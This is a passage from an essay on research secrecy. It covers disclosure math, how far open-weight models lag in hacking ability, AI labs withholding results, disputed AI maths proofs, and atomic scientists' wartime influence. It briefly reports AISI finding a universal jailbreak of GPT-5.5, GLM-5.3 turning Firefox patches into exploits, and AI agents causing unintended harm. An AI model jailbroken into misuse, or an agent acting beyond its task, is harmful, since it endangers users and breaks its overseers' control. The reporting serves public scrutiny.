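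The second figure depends heavily on the teams' errors being independent. AI laboratories use many of the same tests and hire from one another, so a flaw in a popular safety test could mislead all of them at once. Suppose this happens 5% of the time, and each team also makes enough separate mistakes to bring its total chance of error back to 10%. The table compares this case with the two extremes.

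| Who can release | All errors independent | About half of each team's errors shared | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one team | 69% | 48% | 10% |
| Six of eleven must agree | 0.03% | 5% | 10% |

Voting corrects only the mistakes that teams make independently. When half the errors are shared, a majority rule still helps a great deal, but it fails about 170 times as often as it would if all errors were independent.

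Teams also respond to one another, which the simple model leaves out. The French published partly because they believed others would, or already had. Something similar could happen among AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their models that are most capable of exploiting security flaws. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find such flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai would give selected security partners early access and delay public release of the weights by two weeks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary limit with the lasting rules of the American firms. Z.ai may have judged the danger differently, or it may have wanted customers. Bostrom and colleagues' model accounts only for differences in judgement,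 so where money is involved the chance of release is presumably higher than it predicts.

The opposite failure occurs when any one team can block a release. Suppose releasing would do good, each of the eleven teams has a veto, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging release dangerous. The chance that at least one team blocks the release is again about 69%. Bostrom and colleagues compare such cases to the vetoes of the permanent members of the UN Security Council. Requiring a review board to approve releases unanimously therefore makes harmful releases less likely but wrongful blocks more likely, and each added member further raises the chance of a wrongful block.

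"The Unilateralist's Curse" proposes a "principle of conformity", under which people who could each act alone become less willing to do so. Teams can vote, follow an existing institution, or each require a larger margin of benefit over harm before acting. Someone can follow the principle while still thinking the group is wrong, as Bohr did when he drafted his letter to Copenhagen and Fermi did when he deferred to the majority.

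Bostrom and colleagues admit that history may not favour their principle, since much progress began with people who defied their contemporaries. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War and would surely have lost a vote among officials with access to them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* centres its criticism on this admission. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of mavericks better than their failures, and that the vote could include more people than those able to act. The Ellsberg case does show that a vote limited to insiders can protect them, but it seems a poor guide to decisions about weapons, because he exposed a government's actions, whereas releasing an attack tool gives strangers a new power.

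### Rediscovery and leaks

Outsiders can work out even well-kept secrets. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had kept it secret, but staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* pieced the mechanism together and published it. Bernstein recounts that the physicist Keith Brueckner applied for patents on ideas for fusion power in 1969 and learned that the ideas were classified because weapons scientists had already thought of them. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer held by the Soviet Union after the Second World War, knew nothing about centrifuges when his captors set him to work on them, but he designed one far more efficient than the wartime American model.

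Bernstein concludes that the information needed to build a nuclear weapon has long circulated, and that the real obstacle is getting the uranium or plutonium. Attacks on software have no comparable obstacle, because someone who has the technique needs little more than a computer. If secrecy fails, much less remains to prevent an attack.

A leak is another case in which one person decides for everyone. In the earlier worked example, when attackers would have made half of their attempts anyway, telling only defenders was better than silence if the chance of a leak was below 36%. If each organisation that receives the result has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak passes 36% at the 45th organisation. Real chances vary widely, but sharing a result with every bank and software maker that needs it would involve far more than 45 organisations. In 2023 Meta gave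 approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and copies were circulating publicly within about a week.

A software fix can also reveal the flaw it removes, because an attacker can compare the old code with the new. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the company ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who are slow to update. AI has weakened this precaution. *Open-weight models*, a page from the research group Epoch AI, lists an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3 used Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

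### How far open-weight models lag

Researchers can measure only indirectly how long AI companies' secrets last, for example by tracking how long it takes models that anyone can download to match the best closed ones.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated this lag at four months on average, using an index that combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. For each day from January to late May, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better. This test favors open models, because it counts them as level if they score higher in at least 5% of resamplings of the benchmark data. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag rose to six months. The average gap on the index was 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the difference between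 GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Epoch AI gives two reasons the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and leading companies do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), looked at hacking ability alone. It estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or analysing an unfamiliar program, with five attempts at each. On these, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models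 released four months earlier. The seven-month figure comes from simulated networks in which a model must carry out a long attack by itself. One has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it.

AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because the networks were few and lacked the active defenders and alarms of a well-protected company. It made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. It also warns that the result does not predict how soon open models will match the large jumps in hacking ability it saw in April 2026 from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In October Epoch AI put open models' lag in hacking ability at six to seven months, with the newer GLM-5.3 as the best open model. The two organisations used different tests, so the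 gap may not have widened.

These figures describe models, and a single method can stay secret for a much longer or shorter time. A developer can match a rival's score by using more computing power, different training data or the outputs of the rival's model, so the capability can spread while the rival's method stays secret. A short description of a method can also leak in an afternoon, long before anyone builds a model from it.

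Both studies also measure the time from a model's release until the first open-weight model catches up. But a company may make a discovery months before release, and another company with closed models or a government laboratory may find the same thing before any open-weight model catches up.

Average lags also hide how much individual results vary. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4. But DeepSeek-R1, a capable open-weight model, came only four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, the "reasoning" model it resembled, which works through problems at length before answering. The lags for the atomic secrets varied even more. Groups at Columbia and in Paris found the fission neutrons almost simultaneously, while German scientists remained mistaken about carbon for the rest of the war. Someone deciding whether to withhold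 a particular result should therefore use the average lag only as a rough starting point, and ask how many groups are working on the same question and how hard the missing step is.

### What a delay of months is worth

The value of a delay depends on how much defenders can finish before it ends. Suppose they start at once and protect systems at a steady pace, and that withholding keeps the result from attackers for six months. If protecting every system takes two months, the delay prevents all of the exposure. If it takes a year, the delay prevents three quarters of the exposure, because attackers miss the period when most systems are still vulnerable. If it takes ten years, the delay prevents only about 10%.

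Web browsers are among the more favourable cases for withholding. Anthropic reported that one of its models found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks, and that Mozilla sent repairs to hundreds of millions of users in one new version. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that after gaining access to Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months. A lag of four months leaves time for several such rounds of repairs. For these flaws, a few months of controlled access to a powerful model can help defenders a great deal, provided that users install each repair before attackers can use it to work out the flaw.

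Many organisations cannot adapt as quickly as attackers. A critic of open release quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* pointed out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The software developer jyn argues in *a year to fix security* that finding and fixing flaws has become fast and that the hard part is now getting the fixes installed. Greater secrecy about the flaws does little for a hospital with no staff to install updates.

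A short delay in publication can still matter a great deal if the danger has an end date. The physicists who kept the carbon measurement secret needed the German error to last only until the end of the war. The danger to RSA and elliptic curves has no end date, and replacing them will take years, so withholding a new attack for six months would cover only a small part of that time.

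## Commercial secrecy and what outsiders can no longer check

Developers sometimes withhold research that no attacker could use, such as a better way of training models. The acceleration argument for this secrecy is that publishing such research helps every other developer. That may bring powerful AI closer and shorten the lead that a careful developer could have used to work on safety.

Suppose a careful developer needs 24 more months to build a very powerful system and a careless rival needs 36. The careful developer finds a method that doubles the speed of the remaining work. If it keeps the method secret, it finishes in 12 months, 24 months ahead of the rival. If it publishes, the rival finishes in 18 months and the lead is only six. Only the longer lead leaves enough time for a year of safety work. Publishing also halves the 12-month lead the careful developer had before the discovery,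 even though the method speeds up both developers equally.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom, who helped formulate the unilateralist's curse, argued that openness was mostly beneficial in the short term. In the longer term, he warned, openness about source code and science could make the race between developers so close that none could win while using a safety method that slowed it down. He saw much less danger in openness about safety methods and developers' goals.

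In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues imagine 20 laboratories all within three months of the leader. Each is under pressure to be less cautious, and when one gives in, the pressure on the others grows. Wasil and colleagues admit that secrecy also keeps out researchers who might have found flaws, and that it reduces the danger of such a race only if the leading developers are relatively responsible.

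Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to see whether a developer uses its lead to work on safety. The lead may also be short. Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were only about four months behind on average in 2026, even though leading developers already kept much of their work to themselves.

### From caution to competition

In 2023 two leading companies used versions of this argument to explain their own publication policies. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever told The Verge that the company had been "wrong" to share its research so widely, according to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*. He expected AI to become so powerful that giving it away would make no sense. Anthropic wrote that it rarely published work on model capabilities because it did not want to speed up AI progress, as Wasil and colleagues recount.

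Both companies now publicise what their models achieve but disclose much less about how they made those models. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* describes their mathematical results as an unusual form of marketing. Anthropic, which published its cryptography papers in November 2026, is now publicly traded.

OpenAI has begun to argue for a kind of openness that might slow the AI race. Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits on models, based partly on how well they predict the next piece of text. Developers would not cross these limits until they could better understand and monitor their models. Rivals would struggle to agree on a limit without knowing how close each of them is to it. Sam Altman, the chief executive, also said that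 OpenAI was providing "a lot of transparency" about its progress in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large amount of data.

News of a success can accelerate a race even if the method stays secret. OpenAI says it put its best model to work on the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems that each carried a $1 million prize, only after hearing a rumour that Anthropic had solved at least one. It then spent millions of dollars on computing, although Anthropic had not published a method for it to copy.

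Secrecy about methods also protects revenue. In the same interview, Sutskever said that OpenAI was withholding details of how it built GPT-4 more because of competition than safety, for the moment. Google changed its publication rules in early 2023, partly out of concern that its papers had helped OpenAI build ChatGPT. According to a Washington Post report that Fox Business summarised, Google's researchers could publish AI papers only after the company had a chance to use the findings in products.

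Publishing can serve a company's commercial interests, because papers attract investors and talented researchers. A company that cared only about profit would publish some of its work and withhold the rest, as a cautious company would, so the main evidence of a company's motives is which papers it withholds.

### Google DeepMind's publication rules

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Many other outlets repeated the article's claims without adding independent evidence.

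According to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), DeepMind's new rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and required several approvals before publication. TechList's *Google DeepMind Delays AI Research Publications to Stay Ahead of Competitors* adds that the embargo applied to "strategic" research on generative AI. Three former scientists said the company was reluctant to release studies that could help competitors or that showed weaknesses in Gemini, Google's main model.

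DeepMind also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, including a paper on vulnerabilities in ChatGPT, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. An employee told the Financial Times that DeepMind blocked the paper because publishing it might have looked like retaliation. A person close to the company said it does not block papers about security flaws and gives the affected firm a chance to fix them first. DeepMind said more generally that it remained committed to advancing AI research while balancing strategic and competitive interests.

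Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI startup Iris.ai, said it was hard to imagine Google releasing something like AlphaFold as readily under the new rules. Biologists worldwide use AlphaFold to predict the shapes of proteins. Her company stands to gain from Google's openness, and the embargo might well not have applied to AlphaFold if it covered only strategic generative AI.

### Telling a safety reason from a commercial one

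Outsiders can rarely see a company's motives, but they can ask some questions about its conduct:

- Does the company tell the people who could defend against the danger? Anyone who hides a flaw for safety's sake has the same reason to warn whoever can repair it.
- Does it hold back unflattering results more readily than flattering ones? A dangerous result may make the company look good or bad, so a rule aimed at danger should stop both kinds.
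- When does the restriction end? If the worry is misuse, it should end when a defence is in place. If the worry is competition, it is more likely to end when a product ships.
- Does the company sell the thing that it will not describe? Withholding a model costs sales, while withholding a paper about a model already on sale usually costs none.
- Will it show the details to someone who can judge them but does not compete with it, such as a government institute? A company worried only about misuse has little reason to refuse.

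The acceleration argument makes it hard to set an end date for withholding research, because no patch would make a general advance safe to publish. A company that relies on this argument could still set a date for reconsidering. It could also deposit withheld findings in a private, time-stamped archive, as Wasil and colleagues propose, so that others could later establish what it had known and when.

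DeepMind's reported withholding of research is hardest to justify when the results are unflattering. A study in which Gemini scores below a rival contains no tools or methods that would help an attacker or a competitor, so neither the misuse argument nor the acceleration argument supports holding it back. A study that found Gemini less safe might contain instructions for defeating its safeguards, but the researchers could remove those and publish the scores.

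The blocked ChatGPT paper is more puzzling, since a company that only wanted to look better than its rival would have published it. If the employee was right about the reason, DeepMind blocked it to manage its relations with OpenAI. The people who could fix the flaw would have learned of it only if DeepMind followed the disclosure practice its defender described.

The embargo lasts a uniform six months, a period not based on any particular danger, and it gives Google a head start. The company could use that time for safety work, as the acceleration argument recommends. But when it restricted papers in 2023, it also sped up turning them into products, according to the Washington Post. This and DeepMind's own reference to competitive interests suggest that the motive was mainly commercial. Companies have always kept trade secrets, and there is nothing sinister in that, but DeepMind's restrictions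 deserve none of the deference that people might give to a safety measure.

### Claims nobody can reproduce

Outsiders can correct a company's claims only if they can see the evidence. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists the problems, replied right away that the model had only found published solutions he had missed. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the researchers admitted their mistake.

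Bloom could do this because he knew which problems OpenAI meant. In September 2026 the company said that an unreleased model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems, but it did not name them or say when it would publish the proofs, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Mathematicians were already angry. On 8 September OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow. Three days later 25 Fields Medal winners warned that AI companies' goals and their own were "severely misaligned". They wrote that solving problems is only a means to understanding, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026).

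OpenAI responded by helping to set up AGMAI, an advisory group of nine mathematicians. According to El Comercio's *OpenAI reúne a un grupo de matemáticos de élite tras la polémica*, the members take no money from OpenAI and may publish their advice, but they do not advise on how fast the company proceeds. One member, Martin Hairer, said it would be very naive to think that AI laboratories would not try to bend the group's words to suit their public relations.

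AGMAI surveyed mathematicians and received more than 600 replies. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) then asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists cannot use. It said companies that do so anyway should release significant results as soon as possible, with the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. When releasing many results at once, they should also disclose how many problems of similar difficulty the model failed to solve. Without that figure, readers cannot tell a model that solves ten problems out of ten from one that solves ten out of a thousand.

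On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts under an open licence. It followed some of the advice by summarising some of the model's reasoning, estimating the computing used and disclosing that it had posed roughly 4,000 problems. It did not publish the prompts, so readers cannot tell how much people helped the model. It also did not name the model, which others would need in order to repeat the attempt.

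People had good reasons to admire the release. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a human who had proved the release's result on the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, would instantly win a Fields Medal. OpenAI had also published results it could have kept secret.

Readers found nonsensical explanations and results that others had already proved in the papers OpenAI released, and the company soon retracted or corrected several of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*. A mathematician quoted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) found one paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it. The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, called the release a demonstration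 of power, according to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*.

### The proof that five physicists kept

On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results and released the model's output for two of them. The third concerned Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Proving that the theory rests on sound mathematics is one half of another Millennium problem, and OpenAI said its model had done this. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), OpenAI gave the 1,147-page proof to five outside physicists, who said they wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it.

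On 10 November the physicists said they were satisfied. They published about a million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check a proof's logic, but withheld the written proof. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* noted that they gave no reason for withholding it and did not claim to understand it fully. They released the written proof in late November, more than two months after the model produced it.

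Peter Woit, a Columbia University mathematician and long-standing critic of hype in physics, followed the affair on his blog. His post *The Shepherds Release the Flock* reports the physicists' defence, and a reader's comment below it quotes their statement. The physicists said that OpenAI had brought them an important claim they had neither expected nor asked for, and that they felt responsible for checking it before passing it on.

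Concern about errors was reasonable after the October retractions, but it was a reason to delay the announcement along with the proof. OpenAI announced the claim at once, while the physicists held the evidence. The same reader compared this to a paper archive whose moderators post titles and abstracts but withhold the papers. AGMAI had already suggested that where checking a proof by computer would take too long, companies should publish it anyway and state clearly how much of it has been checked. In October the group called for the immediate release of the Yang–Mills material, as Woit noted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026).

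Outsiders need both the written proof and the code to check whether they match. OpenAI published both for Navier–Stokes, and on 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge University reported that they did not match. Hansen thought the code probably solved the problem, and OpenAI said its models might have found two different proofs. Nobody outside the chosen group could make the same comparison for Yang–Mills until late November.

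OpenAI's announcement had also promised "a unified completion of the Standard Model", the accepted theory of particles and forces. Woit could not check this claim until he saw the manuscript a month later. He objected that its theory had nothing to do with the Standard Model because it lacked a Higgs field, which gives particles their mass in that model.

His argument about the Yang–Mills proof itself is weaker. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he argued that the official description of the problem excludes the kind of proof OpenAI had produced. But Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten co-wrote that description, and Jaffe was one of the five physicists who accepted the result, while Witten called it a "very important milestone".

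No one gave a safety reason for keeping the proof secret. The physicists were still withholding the written proof when the code was released, but within hours other groups were using AI to derive similar proofs from the code. Woit regards the affair as publicity for OpenAI, which was planning to sell shares at a valuation of up to $1.4 trillion. The company benefited from a month of headlines that nobody could properly challenge. But the physicists may simply have been cautious, or have wanted to study the proof first.

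Publishing a result does not guarantee that anyone can check it either. Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, and Ethan Sussman publicly posted their own work on Yang–Mills. According to Woit, their version of the four-dimensional proof ran to tens of thousands of unchecked pages.

Companies sometimes announce a result long before they publish the method. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its AlphaProof system had solved three difficult competition problems, but more than a year passed before a journal published the methods, according to Scientific American. Peer review may account for some of that delay.

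### Safety research without its object

Safety researchers can't always work like mathematicians, who can eventually check a proof without knowing how a model found it. They often have to examine the model itself, and the version they examine may differ from the one on sale. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the British institute AISI took six hours to find a "universal jailbreak" that worked for every kind of request it tried. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and the fix may have been sound, but AISI, a capable and discreet assessor, could not properly test the final configuration. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) pointed out that the public therefore had only the company's word.

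Reports of accidents have similar gaps. The security company Manifold examined 59 public incidents from July 2025 to September 2026 in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, caused unintended harm. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026), companies took a median of 70 days to disclose an incident. They fully explained the root cause in 24% of cases and named the exact model and version in 12%.

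Manifold sells protection against such incidents, so it has an interest in making them look badly handled. A company may also need time to fix the vulnerability that an agent used. But the model's name seldom helps an intruder, and other firms need it to check whether they use the same model.

### Joining the company to see the evidence

Secrecy gives experts a reason to work for the companies they study. Transformer's newsletter item *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* lists economists and philosophers who left universities for Anthropic and Google DeepMind in 2026. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median salary of an American professor in fields like economics or philosophy, but access may tempt them even more than money, according to the newsletter. They learn more inside the companies, though their contracts may limit what they can share. Their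 departure leaves fewer outsiders who know enough to challenge what a company says about itself.

Outsiders may become secretive too. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working with Alpöge on equations related to Navier–Stokes, accused OpenAI of copying their approach after word of it spread. OpenAI denied having had any access to their work. Buckmaster said that younger mathematicians now feared that their use of AI tools had contributed to OpenAI's results, and might talk less about their research. Woit's *Getting Access* reports that some sessions at a physics workshop in October admitted only academics, because participants worried that the companies would use better models to exploit their ideas. Woit also relays hearsay that some theorists there were negotiating preferred access to the models for a small group.

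Mathematicians have proposed an alternative to depending on the companies. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, drawn up in 2026, calls for public investment in computing, according to The Next Web. With enough investment, universities could build and study models whose workings anyone may inspect. Those computers still would not let them check a company's claims about a model it has not released.

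## What say the atomic scientists had once their work was secret

Experts who join an AI company can see evidence that outsiders cannot, but the company does not have to act on their conclusions. The physicists who built the atomic bomb are the best-documented example of this position. They understood the weapon before the politicians did, some of them could reach presidents and prime ministers, and for a decade they tried to influence what governments did with it.

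Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis concluded from the atomic scientists' wartime attempts to influence decisions that only the person who makes a decision can "reliably" affect it, according to Langosco (2022), who reviewed their report in *The Scientists, the Statesmen, and the Bomb*. Expertise, good arguments, prestige and access are not enough, they wrote, because those in power may ignore someone who has all four.

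If this is right, scientists who give up control of a result also lose any dependable say in how people use it. But secrecy was only one of the physicists' difficulties. They were also civilians in wartime, most ranked far below the officials they wanted to persuade, and they disagreed with one another.

### The order to stay out of policy

In 1940 American physicists still ran their own censorship. Control began to pass to the government in 1941, when Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed wartime research, told President Roosevelt of a British report that a bomb was feasible. According to Lerangis's Palladium essay *Leo Szilard’s Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class*, Roosevelt made clear that he would decide how to use the new technology himself, consulting five men. Two of them, Bush and the chemist James Conant, had technical training but had long been administrators.

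Vannevar Bush told President Roosevelt that British scientists advised their government on how to use the atomic bomb. Ord (2022) recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that Roosevelt did not want this in America, and that Bush then instructed the atomic scientists not to consider, discuss or suggest policy. Bush's diaries show that he did this partly to silence two prominent physicists, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton. Ord thinks this was a large mistake, because the politicians spent very little time on the subject and the scientists did much of the best thinking about it. He would have asked the scientists for written advice, with no obligation to follow it.

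General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the army from 1942, insisted on compartmentalisation, which means giving each worker only the information needed for their task. This limits what any one spy or careless talker can give away. It also prevents workers from forming an opinion about a weapon if they do not know they are making it.

Officials listened to scientists, though slowly, on whether a bomb was possible. Lyman Briggs, who headed the first American uranium committee, filed the British report away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had responded. He told Lawrence about the results, and both men pressed Washington to act. Lerangis gives less weight to such pressure, because Bush ignored an unofficial copy of the report and went to the president only when the official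 one reached him months later. On either account, scientists' findings changed what the US government did.

### Bohr's appeal to Churchill and Roosevelt, 1944

Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and visited Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where scientists were designing the bomb. According to *Not just Oppenheimer* (von Hippel, 2024), Bohr immediately began to worry about an arms race with the Soviet Union. In a memo for Roosevelt, he argued that only a universal agreement could prevent one, and that it would require countries to be open about their industry and military preparations. He wanted the Allies to tell the Soviet government about the project before they used the bomb, and thought friendships between scientists of different countries could provide the first contact.

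Admirers got Bohr meetings with Churchill and Roosevelt. Churchill rejected the idea and told his science adviser that Bohr "ought to be confined" or at least made to see how close he was to "mortal crimes". Roosevelt told Bohr that he agreed with him and expected Churchill to change his mind. A month later the two leaders met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, and agreed to keep the project secret, continue developing the weapon after the war and put Bohr under surveillance.

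Ord writes that Bohr convinced Roosevelt of his ideas. Perhaps he did briefly, but the president then agreed to the opposite of what Bohr had asked for, so it is hard to credit Bohr with any influence on the decision.

Compartmentalisation hardly affected Bohr, who knew what the laboratory was building and discussed the consequences at length with the people there. But secrecy limited his influence in other ways. Churchill could treat him as a security risk instead of an adviser because he was proposing to reveal a secret. And once Churchill and Roosevelt had both refused his proposal, Bohr could not take his case to Parliament, Congress or the newspapers without disclosing the project.

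Higher rank might not have helped Bohr. Bush and Conant, who belonged to Roosevelt's policy group, wrote a memo in September 1944. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) lists it with Bohr's among the early proposals for international control. Neither memo led to negotiations with Stalin before Hiroshima.

Ord thinks, with hindsight, that approaching Stalin as Bohr proposed would have done little harm, because Soviet spies were already sending the secrets to Moscow. Churchill may therefore have been wrong about the danger. But Ord is unsure whether the approach would have done much to avoid the Cold War, or whether it was a good idea given what people knew at the time.

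### Rotblat's silent departure

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the British programme because he feared a German bomb, and he moved to Los Alamos when the Americans absorbed it. In 1944 American intelligence concluded that Germany had no serious bomb project. By Rotblat's account, Groves told a dinner group that the American project's purpose was now to "subdue" the Soviet Union. Rotblat left, and according to von Hippel he was the only scientist to quit the project on moral grounds.

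Rotblat's departure had no visible effect. Daniel Ellsberg later wrote that officials threatened to deport Rotblat if he revealed his reasons, because they feared others would follow him. If so, the threat kept his colleagues from hearing why he left. But secrecy cannot explain why nearly everyone else stayed. The work went on after Germany surrendered in May 1945, even though anyone could tell from public news that the race with Hitler was over. By then the scientists were close to finishing, and the war with Japan continued.

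### Szilard's visit to Byrnes, May 1945

In March 1945 Leo Szilard, who had organised the earlier self-censorship, wrote a memorandum asking Roosevelt to consider the bomb's role after the war as well as its use during it. According to CERN Courier, Einstein asked the president to meet Szilard, writing that he had "much confidence in Szilard's judgement". Roosevelt died in April before the meeting could take place. A commenter on Langosco's review suggested that Szilard might have succeeded if the president had lived a few days longer. That seems optimistic, given what Roosevelt had done after listening to Bohr.

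Szilard knew nobody close to Harry Truman, the new president, so he got an appointment at the White House through some of Truman's old associates in Kansas City. When he arrived, officials sent him on to James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state. At Byrnes's home in South Carolina, Szilard argued against using the bomb on Japan, warned of an arms race, and proposed that a group of scientists advise the Cabinet directly.

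Byrnes later wrote that Szilard had complained of not knowing enough about government policy on the bomb, and that his "desire to participate in policymaking" had made a bad impression. The complaint was accurate, because compartmentalisation had kept Szilard from learning what the government intended. He therefore had to argue against a plan he had not seen, with a man who knew much more about it. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) adds that Byrnes refused to pass Szilard's memorandum to Truman.

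According to Szilard, Byrnes also said that the project had cost two billion dollars and that Congress would want to know what it had got for the money. Ord calls this a terrible reason to drop a bomb. Secrecy probably made that reason more tempting. Congress had paid for the project with almost no chance to question it, so officials expected to have to justify the whole expense at once when the war ended.

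Still, Byrnes objected mainly to Szilard's wish to take part in political decisions, and would presumably have objected even if Szilard had been fully informed. Szilard also did not speak for his whole profession. On the same trip to Washington, he tried to persuade J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, that the United States should not use the bomb on Japanese cities, but Oppenheimer disagreed.

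### The Franck Report and the scientific panel

Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory had finished much of their work by 1943 and had time to think about what would follow. In the spring of 1945 Compton, who directed the laboratory, allowed the chemist and physicist James Franck to organise a study of the bomb's social and political implications. The political scientist John Mark Hansen recounts in The Atlantic's *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity* that Franck had served in the German unit that introduced chlorine gas in the First World War, and had come to regret it deeply.

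Franck and six colleagues, including Szilard, argued in their report that a surprise nuclear attack on Japan would make an arms race with the Soviet Union inevitable. They recommended first demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the new United Nations. *Argumentations of the scientists* paraphrases the preamble as saying that they claimed no special authority on such questions, but spoke because they knew of a danger that secrecy had hidden from everyone else. That knowledge was their best reason to expect a hearing, though secrecy also limited their audience to officials.

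Compton sent the report to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, who chaired the Interim Committee that advised on the bomb. The committee asked its scientific panel of Oppenheimer, Compton, Lawrence and Enrico Fermi whether any demonstration could make Japan surrender as effectively as bombing cities. They answered that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

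Von Hippel criticises the question for leaving out the Franck group's main concern, which was what the Soviet leaders would conclude from a secret Anglo-American decision to use the bomb without warning. The panel could have raised this anyway, and some members may have considered it, but the question was so narrow that it was easy to answer without addressing it.

The panel also lacked information. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that its members had known almost nothing about the military situation in Japan, including whether an invasion was unavoidable. So even the four best-placed scientists in the project advised on ending the war without knowing how close it was to ending. In their reply, they said they had no special competence in political and military matters.

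A fuller briefing probably would not have changed the result. Two weeks before the panel replied, the Interim Committee had already recommended using the bomb without prior warning. The panel's four members had the access that Szilard wanted, and they used it to support a policy he opposed.

### The petition of July 1945

Szilard next wrote a petition to Truman. He first asked the government not to use the bomb at all, but softened later drafts to attract more signatures. The final version called for Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless the surrender terms had been made public in detail and Japan had refused them. Szilard and 69 others signed it.

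The small number of signatures on Szilard's petition is poor evidence that the rest of the project's workers approved of the bombing. The project employed about one in a thousand Americans at its peak, but most of them did not know they were working on a bomb, and Szilard could not tell them. Many people were willing to sign at Oak Ridge, the uranium plant in Tennessee, but the military stopped the petition from circulating there. Officers argued that it was a security risk because it implied that the project had a usable weapon, an argument that would have ruled out any petition about the bomb.

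At Los Alamos, where people did know, another scientist, Robert Oppenheimer, stopped the petition. Edward Teller, who had helped Szilard press for secrecy in 1939, brought it there to collect signatures and asked Oppenheimer's advice. Oppenheimer told him that scientists had no business applying that kind of political pressure and knew too little to do so. Teller gave up, and later said he was ashamed of having done so.

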